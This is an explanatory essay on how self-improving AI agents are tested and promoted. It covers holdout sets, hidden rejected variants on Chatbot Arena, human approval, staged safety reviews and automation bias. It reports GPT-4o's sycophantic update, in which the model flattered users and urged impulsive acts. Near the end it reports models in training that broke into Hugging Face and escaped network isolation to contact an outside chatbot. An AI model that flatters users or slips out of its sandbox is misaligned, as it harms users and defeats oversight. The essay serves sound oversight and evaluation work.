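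On 201 sealed test tasks, the resulting harness gained 10.16 points, compared with 6.34 for a search that ignored the predictions and promoted edits by score alone. The difference is about eight tasks, and Yang and colleagues report only one search of each kind, so luck may explain part of it. Both searches kept a record of rejected edits, so the experiment tests whether checking predictions helps but can't show whether remembering failures does.

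### What hidden rejections do to a score

The log in *Regimes* lets readers see how much selection took place. Across five runs, the loop produced 44 candidates. One failed a check of its code, 27 failed on the development questions, two failed on the held-out questions and 14 passed. So 16 candidates reached the held-out questions, seven of them in the run that promoted too much. Readers who saw only the 14 promotions couldn't tell how many candidates the loop had tested on those questions.

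Outsiders had this problem with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that companies could test many unreleased variants there and publish the score of only one. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the authors work at Cohere, which also enters models in the rankings.

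Singh and colleagues simulated the advantage but give two very different estimates. In one, testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in the other, testing 20 raises it by about 50. If the variants' scores follow a bell curve, the estimates imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points respectively. LMArena, which operates the site, makes a similar objection in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, saying that the size of the effect depends on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

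Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that this difference is within the margin of error, which was about 20 points for each score. But a company that publishes only the better score benefits from this error. If the margins are 95 percent intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score a little over 20 points too high on average.

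New votes would remove that part of the advantage, but not real differences between variants. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. Some of that gap may be real, and if so, choosing the better version is reasonable. The published score would still overstate the company's progress if the winning variant suits Arena's voters better than it suits other users.

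Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of variants tested at once, for instance to three. LMArena said that all companies may test several variants, and that it publishes results only for models the public can use. It promised that if a company tested more than 10 variants at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrived. The programmer Simon Willison objected that an earlier reply from LMArena ignored the unpublished scores, which would show how well companies are doing at building useful models.

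The provisional label deals with luck, but it doesn't show how many variants failed. LMArena could publish the number of variants and their scores without naming them, which would reveal little about unreleased products. A company that advertises the repair agent's score should also report how many versions it tested on the same tasks.

### When a counterexample has to leave the holdout

If the custodian shows the repair agent's developers the 45 holdout tasks that the candidate lost, and the developers use them to improve the agent, those tasks no longer belong in the holdout. The custodian has to move them to the regression suite and add new tasks to the holdout.

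Replacing only those 45 tasks would bias the holdout. On the other 955 tasks, the candidate solved 715 and the incumbent 655. Both would probably solve about 32 of the 45 new tasks, so the candidate's lead would grow from 15 tasks to about 60 even if the candidate hadn't improved. The developers could resubmit almost the same agent and pass easily. To avoid this, the custodian can replace the whole holdout or release tasks chosen at random. A random sample of 200 would include about nine of the candidate's losses.

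It's usually better to collect counterexamples from development tasks and customers' reports. GUI-HARVEST, for example, examines failures in detail on 80 tasks, uses only average scores from another 80, and keeps the remaining 201 sealed until the search ends. With Qwen3-VL-32B, the gain was 15.2 points on the first group, 14.9 on the second and 10.2 on the sealed tasks. Part of the difference may come from selecting edits by their scores on the first two groups. But the original harness also scored higher on the sealed tasks than on the others, which left less room for improvement.

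The record of rejected candidates can leak information about the holdout too. If developers or an agent read the record before proposing the next change, it should contain only the verdicts they are allowed to see. The custodian can keep the task-by-task holdout results in a separate copy and release them once the holdout is retired.

Suppose a customer reports that the agent gave a discount on orders of more than ten items instead of ten or more. The developers can add that fault to the regression suite immediately. Someone who doesn't build candidates can then write new holdout tasks with the same kind of boundary, such as free delivery from a certain weight. The share of these tasks in the holdout should reflect how often such faults occur in customers' work. If they make up 2 percent of real faults but 20 percent of the holdout, an agent that is better at boundaries but worse at everything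 else could be promoted. A team that wants to test boundaries more thoroughly can put extra tasks in a separate sealed set with its own score.

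## What does human approval add?

Suppose the repair agent's developers return in the autumn with a better version that combines the review step with the tool that runs a project's own tests. On 1,000 new holdout tasks, the candidate solves 70 that the incumbent fails, and the incumbent solves 40 that the candidate fails. If the two systems were equally good, the candidate would have a lead at least that large about 0.3 percent of the time, so it meets the promotion rule. The only remaining step is for a named person to approve or refuse the change.

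The approver adds little by repeating the statistics and more by asking what the tests leave out. For example, the 1,000 tasks might include no faults in payment code, even though the company has just signed up a bank. By reading twenty of the candidate's repairs, the approver might notice that it copies blocks of code instead of reusing them, which passes every test but makes the next repair harder. The approver can also weigh the 70 gains against the 40 losses by severity, since the sign test counts a misplaced button and a corrupted database equally. Human approval also means that customers know who made the decision if it turns out badly.

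The approver is most useful for problems that nobody has thought of yet. Once somebody has identified a problem, developers can often write a check for it into the promotion rule. For example, they could add payment tasks to the next holdout and limit the amount of copied code.

The approver should be able to refuse a candidate that passed the tests, but not to promote one that failed. Refusals can only lower the chance of promoting a worthless candidate, though they also turn away some good ones. If the approver could also promote a failed candidate because the idea seemed promising, the 5 percent limit would no longer hold. An urgent security fix may justify an exception, and the approver should record it as an exception.

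### What the approver needs to see

A summary that gives only the winning score leaves the approver little to judge. For the new version, the developers could supply the following.

| Item | For the repair agent | What the approver can judge |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | It solves at least 1 point more tasks at no more than 1.5 times the cost | Whether customers need this improvement |
| The comparisons | Results against the incumbent, the original version and the two-attempt comparator | Whether a simpler system would do |
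| The worst failures | The 40 lost tasks, most harmful first, with the full repairs | Whether any loss outweighs the gain |
| The rejected alternatives | Eleven other versions and the reason each one failed | Whether a safer version was available |
| The gaps | No payment code and no very large projects | Whether to limit where the agent may work |
| The rollback plan | Who restores the incumbent, on what signal and how quickly | How much harm a mistake could do |

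The approver shouldn't pass the 40 lost tasks on to anyone who builds candidates.

Other industries put such evidence into a *safety case*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". OpenAI wants structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as a goal for now, because new abilities are harder to foresee than faults in an aircraft or a nuclear plant. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the company expects the process to slow its releases. Because a safety case is written to support a conclusion, the approver also needs to hear from someone who has tried to refute that conclusion.

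Good evidence makes no difference if the approver can't reject the candidate. If the sales team has already announced the launch date, or the approver reports to a manager whose bonus depends on the launch, the approver is only signing off on a decision that someone else made.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT despite a warning from its own testers. The update made the model *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gives its account of how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

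The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the company's offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions, and people seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. No test that counted towards the launch decision measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

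Experienced staff also talk to each new model before launch, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results. It launched the model because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

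The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because its measures included the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped train the model. A model trained to earn approval will probably earn more of it from new users, whether or not its answers are good for them. The testers' unease was valuable because it didn't depend on those ratings.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the update. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the model's previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the update for up to five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

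Afterwards OpenAI changed its approval process so that problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when the A/B test looks good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to publish known limitations with each update.

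This case shows that people can notice a fault that the tests miss, but not how often their unease is justified. Suppose 5 of every 100 updates have a hidden fault, and testers feel uneasy about 3 of those 5 and about 19 of the 95 sound ones. Only 3 of the 22 updates that made them uneasy, or about 14 percent, would then have a real fault. A company that abandoned all 22 would lose 19 sound updates.

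But OpenAI could also have held the update back for a week, asked the testers which conversations had bothered them, written a few hundred similar ones, and run both versions on them. A vague warning is enough reason for a week of testing, even if such warnings are wrong six times out of seven.

### Approval at each change of stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. According to a summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. The review covers the model and its safeguards, and if the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

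| Move | What changes | What OpenAI checks |
|---|---|---|
| From research to staff use | The model leaves its isolated environment and can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems | Alignment and how easily people can monitor the model, including tests for evading restrictions and replays of past coding sessions |
| From staff use to release | Far more people use it, some of whom want it to do harm | More alignment and safety tests, automated attacks, warnings recorded during staff use and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders |

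The staff stage is also a test, on a group small enough for the company to watch closely. For example, OpenAI wrote new tests from the failures it found when a few staff used its model for long tasks.

Who can refuse a release is less clear. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group only recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders, who also have commercial reasons to release, accept or reject the recommendation. The board committee can counter the influence of those reasons only if it hears about a disagreement before the launch. Outsiders could judge the reviews better if OpenAI published how many models had been delayed or rejected as a result.

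CARE, the food-delivery company's customer-service agent, has a simpler procedure, in which a human gives one approval after the tests. Jiang and colleagues call it "human-on-the-loop" because its inspection, diagnosis and training run automatically. In "human-in-the-loop" systems, a person reviews each update as part of the improvement process.

Several of their results call for a decision that an approver can't make from a score alone. The first retrained version raised the combined test score from 93.29 to 94.39, but in live use its satisfaction gap with GPT-5.4 was 8.0 points, up from 4.6 for the previous version. The figures given for the earlier gap imply a standard error of about 2 points. If the later gap was about as uncertain, the 3.4-point difference between them has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the decline could easily be chance. An approver with both results would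 have to decide whether to believe the test, wait for more ratings or keep the new version on a small share of the traffic.

Customers were more satisfied with the latest version than with GPT-5.4 on food quality (by 5.9 points) and late deliveries (by 4.3 points), but less satisfied on refunds and compensation (by 3.3 points). Jiang and colleagues warn that few customers rated each type of case. If the refund gap is real, someone still has to decide whether the gains on food quality and late deliveries justify worse service on refunds.

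A person also has to choose the right measures. One alternative training method produced a model that handed the conversation to human staff in the first turn. Because this model made few decisions, inspectors found serious problems in only 1.88 percent of its conversations, slightly fewer than the 1.97 percent for the version that CARE adopted. But it passed only 15.1 percent of the simulated cases, a failure that the combined score revealed. An approver who saw only the inspection result would have preferred this model.

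### Bank models and medical software

Banks use statistical models for decisions such as who gets a loan, and US regulators have published guidance on checking these models since 2011. The original version said that the people who validate a model should generally not be those who build or use it, and should have no stake in the result. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

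The new guidance keeps the idea of *effective challenge*, which means critical analysis by people who have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. By that standard, a junior colleague of the repair agent's developers would be a poor approver even with excellent judgement, and so would an outside expert whose report the company may ignore.

The guidance gives more weight to how thorough the review is than to whether the reviewers are in a separate department. It also scales the effort with a model's *materiality*, which depends on how much the bank relies on the model and for what purpose. For an unimportant model, the bank may only need to list it and watch for changes. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, the guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The repair agent's team could likewise review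 a reworded error message briefly and a new permission in depth.

However, the guidance doesn't directly address a bank's use of the repair agent, because it excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. It leaves banks to apply their own risk management to these systems. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, reported in July that the agencies planned to ask for information about them. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

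In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed approving a medical device's update method in advance, so that each update would not need its own review. It has since adopted the idea, and a manufacturer can now submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with its device. The agency's final guidance for AI software, issued in December 2024, recommends that the plan describe the planned changes, include a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a plan for software that reads scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners, but not extending its use from adults to children.

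Approving a plan for updates is much faster for a company that updates often, but a flaw in the plan affects every update made under it. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, small losses accumulated when each update was approved by comparing it with the latest version. Whoever approves a plan should therefore first simulate a long series of updates, including gradually worsening ones.

The approach also depends on knowing what kinds of changes to expect. The repair agent's developers could describe in advance how they would reword prompts or replace one dated model version with another. An agent that rewrites its own code may propose a kind of change that no plan covers, and a person then has to review it.

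### Reviewers who trust the machine too much

People who review automated advice tend to accept it even when it contains an error they could have found themselves, which is called *automation bias*. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to about 45 percent.

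Training doesn't remove automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to assess its answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases was about 23 points lower.

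An approver usually has more time than these doctors did, and sees a report instead of a patient. But the approver also knows that the candidate has already passed every test, which makes it easy to say yes. The risk of approving too readily is probably greater when the report opens with a language model's recommendation.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether an approver is careful. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93 percent of the coding agent's permission requests. Some of them have probably stopped reading the requests, but if 93 percent of the requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve just as many. Similarly, an approver who signs 19 of 20 promotions may be careless, or the developers' tests may already have removed the bad candidates.

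A team can test how well its approver catches faults by planting them in candidates, just as it can plant defects to check its tests. For the repair agent, the team could submit a version that passes all the numerical checks but deletes the comments in customers' code. If the approver catches all ten such candidates, the team can be 95 percent confident of a detection rate of at least 74 percent for faults of that kind. The team should use a separate queue for these candidates or block their release automatically, so that a missed fault never reaches a customer.

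It may also help if the approver reads the worst failures first and writes down a provisional decision before seeing the developers' recommendation. The team can test this by comparing how many planted faults the approver catches when the evidence is presented in different orders.

### When there are hundreds of candidates

The strongest practical objection to human approval is that people are too slow. In the forest-cover search by Sun and colleagues, an agent could propose up to 1,600 changes in one run. If a careful review takes half a day, reviewing them all would take 800 working days. During training, OpenAI's models carry out huge numbers of actions that no person inspects individually, and the company cites a case of 10,000 agents working together on one mathematical problem.

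Having people review only the candidates that pass the tests would remove much of this load. REUSE's 3.2 promotions per run would take less than two days to review, while the 13 under the loosest rule would take more than six. A strict promotion rule therefore also saves the approver's time, although nobody then reviews the good candidates it wrongly rejects.

If too many candidates still pass for a person to review them all, the person can approve the rule in advance and examine only the exceptions, much as the Food and Drug Administration does with its plans. For the repair agent, exceptions could include new permissions, a change to the grader, a large drop in performance on any group of tasks, and a gain so large that cheating is a likely explanation. But people can list only the exceptions they foresee. A purely numerical list would not have flagged the GPT-4o update, because its numbers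 were good, so any tester's concern should also count as an exception.

Reviewing a random sample of the other promotions catches some of the faults the list misses. If 5 of 50 automatic promotions share a fault and the approver examines 5 of the 50 at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty promotion is about 42 percent. A sample that small will probably reveal a fault that affects half of the promotions, but it is poor protection against a rare and serious one.

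The other reply is to review only at changes of stage, as OpenAI does. An agent can then replace itself hundreds of times in an isolated environment, where a false promotion does little harm. A person examines the latest version before it reaches staff or customers. That version may differ from the one in use by thirty edits. The approver should see a direct comparison of the two, because GPT-4o's changes had each looked good when OpenAI tested them separately.

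Stage reviews can't prevent harm that a model does before it reaches the next stage. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. On 20 September 2026, another model in training found a gap in the network's defences and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began to investigate 3 minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours.

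OpenAI has since built a control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, they now stop the work automatically and alert the security team. It makes sense to let software stop a run without asking anyone, because a mistaken stop wastes some computing time, while a delay may let a model into another company's systems. Restarting the run or giving the model more freedom can wait for a person to decide.
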